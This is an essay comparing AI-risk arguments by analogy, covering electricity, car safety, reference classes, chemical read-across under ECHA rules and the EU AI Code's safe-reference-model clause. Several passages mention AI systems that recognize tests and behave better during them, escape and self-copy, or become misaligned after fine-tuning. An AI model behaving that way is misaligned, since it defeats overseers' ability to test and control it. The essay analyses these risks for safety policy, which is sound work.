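Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for treating AI as a normal technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had got their point across.

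Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and more slowly change their habits, jobs and laws to fit. A new model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, and doctors have to learn when to distrust it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and dangers both come mainly from its use, so the delays that hold back the benefits also give people time to notice and deal with the dangers.

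Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electricity's gains in factory productivity took about forty years to show. Many factory owners had replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power round the building. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

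Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays in AI. They listed about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only once somebody suspects an infection.

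They also point out that trying AI is different from depending on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The comparison with electricity meets the causal condition better than most AI analogies do when it is used to argue about the economy. It rests on a specific cause, which is that people and organizations change slowly. Because that cause lies in people rather than in the technology, it doesn't matter much that a language model is nothing like an electric motor. The same argument applies to the dangers of AI only where those dangers depend on organizations changing first.

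### Dangers that don't wait

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as a normal technology would, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI, but said their case on misuse had always rested on the balance between attackers and defenders.

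They are fairly hopeful about that balance because of what happened with earlier tools such as fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of odd inputs to a piece of software to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have found flaws for years on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly a defender's tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The authors admit that the early internet was rougher than this suggests, when fifteen-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

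Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They doubt that restricting access to models would achieve much, because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. Governments could instead pay people to find flaws in hospital software, for example, or make sure that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

But defenders then have only those months too. The original essay described adaptation over decades, which leaves ample time to write rules and train people. Programmers can work much faster, and they distributed fixes for the Morris worm within days. A small hospital with old software and no security staff probably can't adapt that quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that the US government has invested too little in resilience.

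The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts rapid progress, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters, because the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads and cautious ones matter much less. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis program, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The paper also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and people went on asking it for facts.

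In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the most important adopters of AI are the AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies can use AI to do AI research without the committee approval a hospital might require. The group expects this research to speed up until AI systems are far more capable than people. It says this doesn't require a sudden jump, because exponential growth can be very fast while still being gradual at every point.

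*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, but says that it "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. The essay adds that if we rejected every forecast of great upheaval because earlier ones had failed, we could never expect a change larger than the largest so far.

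Narayanan and Kapoor point to failed forecasts and also explain why change is slow. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Someone who fears that later period could therefore accept nearly everything they say about the years leading up to it.

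### A century of car crashes

The car is the best-documented case of a dangerous technology that became safer. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, the US death rate fell 93 per cent, from 18.65 per 100 million miles driven in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023. Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates* goes back to 1900. The table uses Cain's figures up to 1995 and the Council's for 2024. The Council's criteria differ somewhat from Cain's.

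| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 1995 | 41,770 | 1.72 |
| 2024 | 42,789 | 1.30 |

A mile of driving was about 13 times as deadly in 1925 as in 2024. The number of deaths still doubled over that period because Americans drove so much more. Safety also doesn't improve by itself, and deaths per mile rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023.

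It is less clear that governments deserve the credit. Congress passed the first general car safety law in 1966, by which time about 1.5 million people had died, according to Cain's yearly figures. But the death rate had already fallen by an average of 3.4 per cent a year between 1925 and 1961, almost as fast as the average of 3.9 per cent a year between 1966 and 1995. Better roads, brakes, hospitals and drivers presumably account for much of the earlier fall. Supporters of the law can point out that the rate had been rising for five years when Congress acted.

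The main remedies inside the car took a long time to reach everyone:

| Remedy | First appeared | American requirement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | 1959 | Belts in new cars, 1968 | 9 years |
| | | First state law on wearing them, 1984 | 25 years |
| Airbag | Patented in 1953 | All new cars from the 1998 models | 45 years |
| Stability control, which brakes single wheels to prevent a skid | 1995 | All new cars from the 2012 models | 17 years |

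Engineering seat belts took less time than getting people to wear them. In the early 1980s, nearly every American car had seat belts, but only about one person in seven used them.

Engineers could not make crashes survivable until someone found out why people died in them. Hugh DeHaven survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War and wondered why he had lived. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 feet or more. He concluded that a body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out and makes the body stop more gradually. Car makers later applied this to dashboards and steering columns.

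The petrol in the same cars has a worse history. Oil companies began adding lead to it in 1923, and in October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning. Their deaths caused a scandal and a brief halt to sales. Lead from car exhaust did far more harm by damaging children's brains, but no parent could trace a child's difficulties to it. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

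### Which AI harms resemble a crash?

Engineers could learn from car crashes because each one was small and separate. Society survived even the worst of them and could study the wrecks and survivors. A weak door latch would also fail in much the same way from one crash to the next. And engineers could take decades to make cars safer because, although many people died in that time, the danger didn't grow out of control.

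Many AI harms are like this. A driverless car hits someone, a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or a program written by an AI system loses a company's records. Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as their main example of safety helping companies succeed. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the field. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records largely explain these results. They may be right, but a handful of companies that differ in many ways is weak evidence.

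They also describe how social media companies' use of AI to choose what people see went badly. Critics blame these systems for many social ills, researchers still disagree about how much harm they do, and regulators have been slow to act. If chatbots make some people lonelier over several years, the harm will be more like that from leaded petrol than that from a car crash.

An engineered epidemic, or a capable AI system that escaped and kept copying itself, would lack most of the features that let people improve cars. A single accident of that kind could do more damage than a century of driving. AI systems that can recognize a test and behave better during it create another difficulty that cars don't, because their test results may not show how they will behave in use.

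Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organizations don't hand important decisions to untried systems. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. Trying systems out first works well against obvious mistakes, but it works against a system that hides its faults only if the testers can detect the deception. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that AI will help to solve.

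Small accidents may also give warning of large ones. The attack on Hugging Face apparently killed nobody, and the agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. But we can learn about a later accident from an earlier one only if they have similar causes. The falls DeHaven studied were useful for car design because the same mechanics apply whether a body hits a pavement or a dashboard. Nobody knows yet how much today's agents have in common with far more capable ones.

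### How the choice of cases fixes the answer

Someone might try to skip these questions about causes and count past cases instead. A reference class is the set of past cases from which we calculate the base rate for a new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a young driver's chance of crashing from the share of young drivers who crashed last year.

If no technology has ever caused a global catastrophe, the base rate is zero, but few people would infer that the next one can't. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way round this. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, his rule of succession puts its chance in the next case at

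(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that before we see any cases, every value of the unknown chance p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n cases in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each quiet case makes low values of p more credible. The average value of p, weighted in this way, is

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

All the counts in this example are invented:

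| Invented reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimated chance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable inventions | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Technologies whose own inventors feared disaster | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The same three, if we count one near miss as a catastrophe | 3 | 1 | 40% |

The first three classes all have a perfect record, and their estimates differ a hundredfold only because the classes contain different numbers of cases. Adding the typewriter and the zip fastener to a class would lower its estimate, but their good record is not evidence about AI, because neither could have caused a catastrophe.

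The 20 per cent is no better founded than the 0.2 per cent. Laplace's rule starts at 50 per cent with no cases, so most of the 20 per cent comes from that starting assumption and very little from the three uneventful cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor make no such estimate. They say that AI risk has "no useful reference class", and that forecasters' numbers, which often differ by a factor of ten or more, are only personal judgments. They use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread but not how dangerous it will be. They can defend this because they have many cases of slow adoption and a cause that explains them, but no case of a machine escaping human control. So anyone who feels safer about catastrophe because electricity turned out well is relying on a reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

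The AI Futures Project replies that other serious risks are in the same position. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Governments still have to decide how much to do about the risk of nuclear war.

### A record that only survivors can keep

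The historical record has a further defect as evidence about human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has made ten dangerous inventions, each with the same chance of killing everyone. If that chance was one in a thousand, humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving all ten, and if it was one in five, about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). Surviving all ten would normally favour the lower risk by about nine to one.

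But in both cases, anyone alive to look at the record finds that humanity has survived every time. Someone who considers only what a living observer could find will therefore conclude that the clean record doesn't favour either number.

Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the inventions weren't very dangerous. A person who can't decide between the two arguments should give the clean record some weight, but less than nine to one.

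The problem applies only to disasters that leave few or no survivors. No invention has killed a tenth of humanity, and if one had, plenty of people would have survived to write about it. This is evidence that technologies rarely cause disasters on that scale. But most of them never had the power to cause one, and nuclear weapons, which did, could easily have done so.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and reference class tennis

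People trust base rates partly because of experiments on planning. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. They told researchers that they had also finished similar work 1 day before the deadline in the past. They would have predicted better by ignoring their plans and relying on that experience. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand.

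Robin Hanson took an outside view of AI in 2008. He identified perhaps four occasions in the history of life when something began to grow much faster than anything had before:

| What grew | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years |
| The number of human hunters | 230,000 years |
| The number of farmers | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

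From this he estimated that after the next such change, the economy would double every one or two weeks. (The speed-ups in the table are roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and 60-fold, and another in that range would cut the 15-year doubling time to between three and fourteen weeks.) He predicted that people would offer reasons why the next change was an exception, and recommended "a wary open mind" towards those reasons.

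Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, objected that the experiments don't support such an ambitious inference. The students' next essay resembles their earlier essays as closely as those resemble one another, so predicting it is like predicting the next ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. He argued that brains, farming villages and factories grew in very different ways, and that self-improving AI would differ from all of them.

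Yudkowsky also showed how easy it is to choose a different class. A reader called taw had classed belief in the coming of superhuman AI with religious prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and he would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". One would expect nothing to happen based on the prophecies, the whole economy to speed up together based on Hanson's cases, and something far stranger based on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called such exchanges "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only weak and vague predictions.

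Hanson answered in the comments that he had never wanted to end the discussion, and had spent far longer on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people. He thought the inside and outside views differed only in degree, since every forecast uses abstractions. Yudkowsky's were "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted him to say what those words left out and how accurate other people's predictions had been when they used them.

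Yudkowsky's barrel comparison gives a usable test of when base rates apply. By that test, they apply to late homework, and probably to how long companies take to adopt new software, but not to the effects of machines that outthink us. Hanson's demand is also fair, because causal stories about unprecedented things are hard to check, and many that people told confidently turned out to be wrong. Neither man had a method with a good record on this kind of question.

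Choosing a good reference class can be impossible even for events with close precedents. *Multitudinous outside views* concludes in hindsight that the best class for predicting the COVID-19 pandemic at its start was diseases whose spread depends on control measures, but that probably no one could have known this beforehand. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases, while "base-raters" thought the world seldom changes so quickly.

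The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks people who set aside the risk of AI as speculative are making the same mistake as those who disagreed with the growthers. The group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's comet in 1910. We can't tell from one pandemic whether AI is a real danger or a false alarm, but the pandemic does support the group's more modest point that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe.

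### Firms and task lengths in 2026

The evidence of 2026 is also mixed, because adoption and ability have moved at very different speeds. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, most American firms still said they didn't use AI. The survey figure doesn't measure how much the others used it.

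The evaluation group METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR later corrected the recent figures downward by up to 20 per cent. By May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure times that long.

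Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. At that rate, task length quadruples in eight months, while the share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth.

Neither figure refutes the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor expected methods to advance quickly while adoption lagged. They also warn that the easiest work to score is the least like a real job, and a model that fails half the time is no use for most jobs. The Census figure is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to spread fast, but its forecast depends mainly on governments, armed forces and AI companies rather than the average firm.

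Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has come closer to being tested. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists persuasion among the predictions that have already failed or soon will. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly.

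The two sides disagree most clearly about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research, but it is very fast adoption by one of the companies that the AI Futures Project said to watch. It also weakens the idea that AI becomes dangerous only after customers adopt it. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was internal to OpenAI, so hospitals, banks and government offices could not yet have adopted it.

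## How regulators judge whether one chemical, or one AI model, can stand in for another

Toxicologists routinely argue by analogy. If nobody has tested a chemical, they may predict its effects from tests on a similar one, a method called read-across. European regulators have written rules for judging these predictions. AI developers now reason in much the same way when they use one model's safety tests to judge another, and the European Union has had rules for that too since 2025.

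### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet syrup. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, and shipped it that autumn as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It didn't check whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. By the usual count, 105 people died, including 34 children. Many of the deaths were from kidney failure.

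Diethylene glycol looks harmless beside some of its chemical relatives. Glycerol, another sweet syrup, is a common ingredient of cakes and sweets, and drug makers today use propylene glycol as a solvent. But ethylene glycol, the poison in antifreeze, is a close relative too. These substances differ in their effects largely because the body turns them into different things:

| Substance | What the body makes from it | Effect of a large drink |
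|---|---|---|
| Propylene glycol | Mainly lactic acid, which muscles also produce | Usually much milder |
| Ethylene glycol | Glycolic and oxalic acids, among others | Kidney failure |
| Diethylene glycol | Diglycolic acid, among others | Kidney failure |

Researchers did not identify diglycolic acid as the likely cause of the kidney damage until about seventy years after the disaster. Nobody at Massengill could have explained the damage correctly in 1937, but the company could have discovered the danger by feeding the solvent to a few rats. In 1938 Congress required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

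### What a company has to show in Europe

A European company that makes or imports a chemical in quantity must register it and supply safety data under a law called REACH. The law allows read-across partly to avoid unnecessary animal tests. The *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, published by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in 2017, describes how the agency's experts judge whether a read-across prediction is good enough to replace a test. They call the tested substance the source and the untested one the target, the terms philosophers use for the two sides of an analogy.

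The two substances must have similar structures, and the company must also give ECHA a hypothesis that explains why the prediction should hold, given their similarities and differences. This requirement is close to Hesse's causal condition for analogies in general. The hypothesis must concern the property being predicted, so evidence that two chemicals irritate the skin equally isn't enough to show that they have the same effect on fertility.

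ECHA recognizes two kinds of hypothesis. In the first, the body turns both substances into the same compound, and that compound alone causes the effect. For example, the body quickly breaks down butyl acetate, a solvent in nail varnish, into butanol and acetic acid, so we can learn something about butyl acetate from tests on butanol. The company still has to show that neither the unchanged substance nor anything else it breaks down into affects the result. In the second, the body is exposed to different compounds, and the company explains why they should act in the same way.

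A company may compare two substances or a whole group. In a group, the strength of the effect may vary, perhaps rising steadily as the molecules get longer. ECHA therefore distinguishes six scenarios:

| What the company compares | Both become the same compound | Different compounds act alike |
|---|---|---|
| One source with one target | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| A group in which the effect varies in strength | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
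| A group in which it doesn't | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |

The choice of scenario can depend on biology. In a 2025 report, the Nordic Council of Ministers applied ECHA's framework to isobutylparaben, a preservative, using butylparaben as the source. Young rats are less able than their mothers to break down butylparaben, so more of it may remain intact in their bodies. The report therefore included scenario 2 in assessing whether exposure around birth would harm the rats' sperm. Regulators used this read-across to help identify isobutylparaben as a substance of very high concern, so the method can support a finding of danger as well as one of safety.

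Once the assessors have picked a scenario, they score the argument on a list of elements. For scenario 1, ECHA lists nine, five of which depend on the proposed mechanism. The other four apply to any comparison between two substances:

1. Has the company identified the source substance precisely, including its impurities?
2. Has it connected the similarities and differences in structure with the prediction?
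3. Is the test on the source reliable, and would it have met the legal requirements for a test of that kind?
4. Did the choice of source bias the result?

Each element gets a score from 1 to 5. A 3 means the assessor accepts the argument with notable reservations, a 2 means better evidence might make it acceptable, and a 1 means more evidence probably won't help. In general, the company needs at least a 3 on every element. An argument with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 fails despite averaging 4.25, because excellent data on the source can't make up for the lack of a reason to think the target is like it.

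The fourth question is whether the company chose its comparison selectively, which Barnett also asked about people who compare AI with a chimpanzee and never with a golden retriever. ECHA asks which other substances the company considered and why it rejected them. The assessor also checks whether those substances would have led to a different prediction, and whether the company used the most worrying study of the source substance.

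A claim that a substance has no harmful effect needs particular care, because there is usually no mechanism to cite as evidence. ECHA suggests that a company might instead show that the substance never reaches the organ it could damage, or doesn't react with anything there.

### Two arguments that fail

Suppose a company asked ECHA to accept tests on propylene glycol as evidence that diethylene glycol doesn't damage the kidneys. The request could do well on the first and third elements, since chemists know exactly what propylene glycol is and have tested it thoroughly. It would fail the second because the body turns the two liquids into different acids, and the acid from diethylene glycol damages the kidneys. Further tests on propylene glycol wouldn't change that, so the second element should score 1. The request would also fail the fourth element if it left out ethylene glycol.

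In practice, disputes are often about whether there is enough evidence for a plausible mechanism. Before ECHA published its framework, EU officials classified many nickel compounds as dangerous, partly on the basis of tests on other nickel compounds. They reasoned that nickel ions cause the harm, and used a compound's solubility in water to estimate how many ions it would release. The Nickel Institute, a trade association, challenged this in court, arguing among other things that solubility in water was too crude a guide to what happens in the body. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge, holding that the authorities had wide discretion in a complex technical matter and had not made a manifest error. This standard is more lenient than the one a scientist would apply, since a method can be crude without being manifestly wrong.

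### Read-across by formula

ECHA's assessors rely on expert judgement, and two experts may judge the same case differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has developed a method called GenRA (generalized read-across) that replaces some of this judgement with a calculation. A program finds the tested chemicals most similar to the target and averages their results, giving more weight to the more similar chemicals.

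One common way to measure the similarity s between two chemicals is to list small structural features, such as a ring or a particular group of atoms:

s = (features that both have) ÷ (features that at least one has)

If two chemicals share 6 features and have 10 different ones between them, s is 0.6. If x is a neighbour's test result, the prediction for the target is

sum(s·x) / sum(s)

Harmful doses vary enormously between chemicals, so toxicologists usually average their logarithms. All the numbers in this example are invented:

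| Neighbour | Similarity, s | Harmful dose (mg per kg of body weight) | x (logarithm of the dose) | s·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| C | 0.5 | 500 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Sum | 2.0 | | | 6.03 |

The predicted logarithm is 6.03 / 2.0, or about 3.0, so the target should become harmful at about 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. The neighbours' values broadly agree, and the prediction looks reasonable.

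Now suppose that A, the nearest neighbour, is harmful at only 10 milligrams. Its x falls to 1, which lowers the sum of s·x to 4.23 and the predicted dose to about 130 milligrams. The prediction is 13 times too high if the target shares whatever makes A poisonous, and about eight times too low if it resembles B and C instead. We can't tell from the similarity scores which is the case, because they don't show which feature makes A poisonous.

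The result could be worse if nobody had tested A, because the program would use only B and C and predict about 1,000 milligrams, which is a hundred times too high if the target is like A. B and C would agree closely enough that nobody would have a reason to doubt the prediction. Chemists call a large change in effect between two very similar molecules an activity cliff. For example, methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but a small drink of methanol can blind someone.

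GenRA resembles the rule that counted similarities and predicted that line segments of equal length would flock together like swans. Its important advantage over that rule is that the EPA's researchers can check its predictions against thousands of animal tests. In results published in 2019, it accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the doses that kill rats. It did much worse for the doses that cause harm over repeated exposure, accounting for less than half of the variation. No method could reach 100 per cent, because two laboratories testing the same chemical often get different answers. Even so, these figures better support using GenRA to decide which chemicals to test first than using it to declare a chemical safe.

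### The EU's rule for AI models

AI developers have practical reasons to want something like read-across. A trial of novices like Hong and colleagues' takes a long time, and companies release new models every few months, many of them slightly changed or cheaper versions of earlier ones.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that could pose "systemic" risks, and names four such risks: help with biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under this part of the law.

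Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the Code has to identify the risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most kinds of test. But the Code relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another, called the safe reference model.

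To use a model as the reference for a particular risk, the developer has to meet three conditions:

1. Either the reference model was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about how the reference model is built, what it can do and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
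3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. After looking for risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", meaning relatively quick tests, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a small increase if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
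3. There is no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous, and no other good reason to think that it is.

The developer must allow a margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

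The main benefit for the developer is less outside scrutiny. If the new model qualifies on a particular risk, the developer doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk before release, and doesn't have to offer outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. It may also be able to avoid publishing a summary of its safety report, but it still has to send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions.

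A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called the clause broad and gave the example of Anthropic's models, of which Opus is larger than Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic trained all three at once, showed that Opus was safe, and gave Sonnet similar safeguards, it could rely on much of its work on Opus for Sonnet.

This argument resembles what ECHA calls a worst-case approach, in which a company uses a source chemical that it expects to be more toxic than the target, so any error in the prediction should be on the side of caution. The argument works for misuse, since a weaker model with the same safeguards should be less useful to a criminal. It works less well for misalignment, because a weaker model may still have picked up worse aims.

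### Carrying results over in 2026

On July 24, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and it judged several of the model's risks partly by comparison with earlier models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company gave these reasons, among others:

| Risk | Earlier model | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Fable 5, which it had judged a "very low" risk | Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies, so its risk is also very low |
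| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Sonnet 4.6 and others, which it had treated as able to give such help | Opus 5 is more capable, so it needs the same kind of protection |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5, which it had judged to be below the company's threshold | Opus 5 is weaker overall in this field, so it is below the threshold too |

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly on all these matters, so the comparisons added to the new evidence rather than replacing it. But the company says it may skip its most labor-intensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when a model isn't at the frontier of capability.

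The second row is the most cautious, because it applies a warning about a weaker model to a stronger one. The third is less straightforward, because Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model. That may be right, but test scores alone wouldn't have settled it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted this reasoning as long as someone had checked whether Opus 5's lower price and higher speed made a difference. Those changes could matter because anyone with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model.

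The judgement in the first row soon became less secure. In its September system card for two newer models, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It had become less certain after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. This mattered for Opus 5 even if that model hadn't changed, because the July argument started from a "very low" risk for Fable 5 and could be no more secure than that judgement.

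Google DeepMind relied more heavily on an earlier model. It had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and found that the model reached none of the capability levels at which the company requires extra precautions. The model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the next version had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant fields and concludes that it was "also unlikely" to reach those levels. The card doesn't give the scores behind this comparison.

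The same card shows why ECHA insists on a separate argument for each property. On an automated test of whether the models followed Google's content policies in several languages, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash. On a similar test of text answers, it did 0.4 points better. When people checked the failures, nearly all were false alarms or not serious. The result also has no direct bearing on weapons or cyberattacks. But we can't assume that two closely related models will match on one safety test because they match on another.

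OpenAI has relied on safety tests of one version of a model to judge a more powerful way of running it. GPT-5's gpt-5-thinking-pro is the same model as gpt-5-thinking, but it uses extra computing to work on a problem in several ways at once. In its *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" and didn't repeat those tests for the pro version.

The two versions have the same parameters, so they probably share most of their tendencies, but their abilities may differ more. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in 10 per cent of attempts. If the system can recognize the right answer, giving it ten independent attempts would raise its chance of success to about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The European Commission lists an increase in the computing a model uses to answer as a change that may require a developer to update its safety report.

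### How the two sets of rules compare

Both sets of rules require a separate argument for each kind of harm, and both tell the person making the argument to look for differences as well as similarities. They differ in how much they ask for:

| | Chemicals: ECHA's framework | AI models: the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|
| What makes two things similar? | A related chemical structure | Test scores, and no known difference that matters |
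| Must someone explain why the result should carry over? | Yes, with a mechanism and supporting data | Only by showing that the conditions are met |
| What must lie behind the source? | A reliable test of the property | A full assessment, or a release before July 2025 |
| Must they justify their choice of source? | Yes, including the alternatives they rejected | Only that it meets the conditions |
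| Who judges the argument? | ECHA's experts | The developer first, with a report to the AI Office |

The exception for models released before July 2025 is hard to justify on scientific grounds. Diethylene glycol was also on the market before 1937, as an industrial chemical, but that didn't show it was safe to drink. The drafters may have wanted a practical starting point, since no model could have completed an assessment under rules that did not yet exist. The exception also requires that the developer have no good reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, but a lack of known problems is weak evidence if nobody has looked carefully.

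The Code is better at preventing long chains of comparison. If a company compared each model only with the one before, small increases could add up to a large one, as ten successive increases of 3 per cent make 34 per cent. Under the Code, a newer model can serve as a reference only after a full assessment, so a developer apparently can't use a model that skipped part of the assessment to justify skipping it for the next one. ECHA likewise wants the source chemical to have actually been tested.

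There is also no settled way to measure how similar two AI models are. Chemists argue about which features matter, but they agree on what a molecule's structure is. Comparing AI models by their design, parameters, training data or test scores could give a different answer each time. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on flawed code, its design stayed the same but its behaviour on other subjects changed, the equivalent of an activity cliff. A developer that compared only the designs of the original and retrained models would have missed the change, and one that tested only their abilities might have missed it too.

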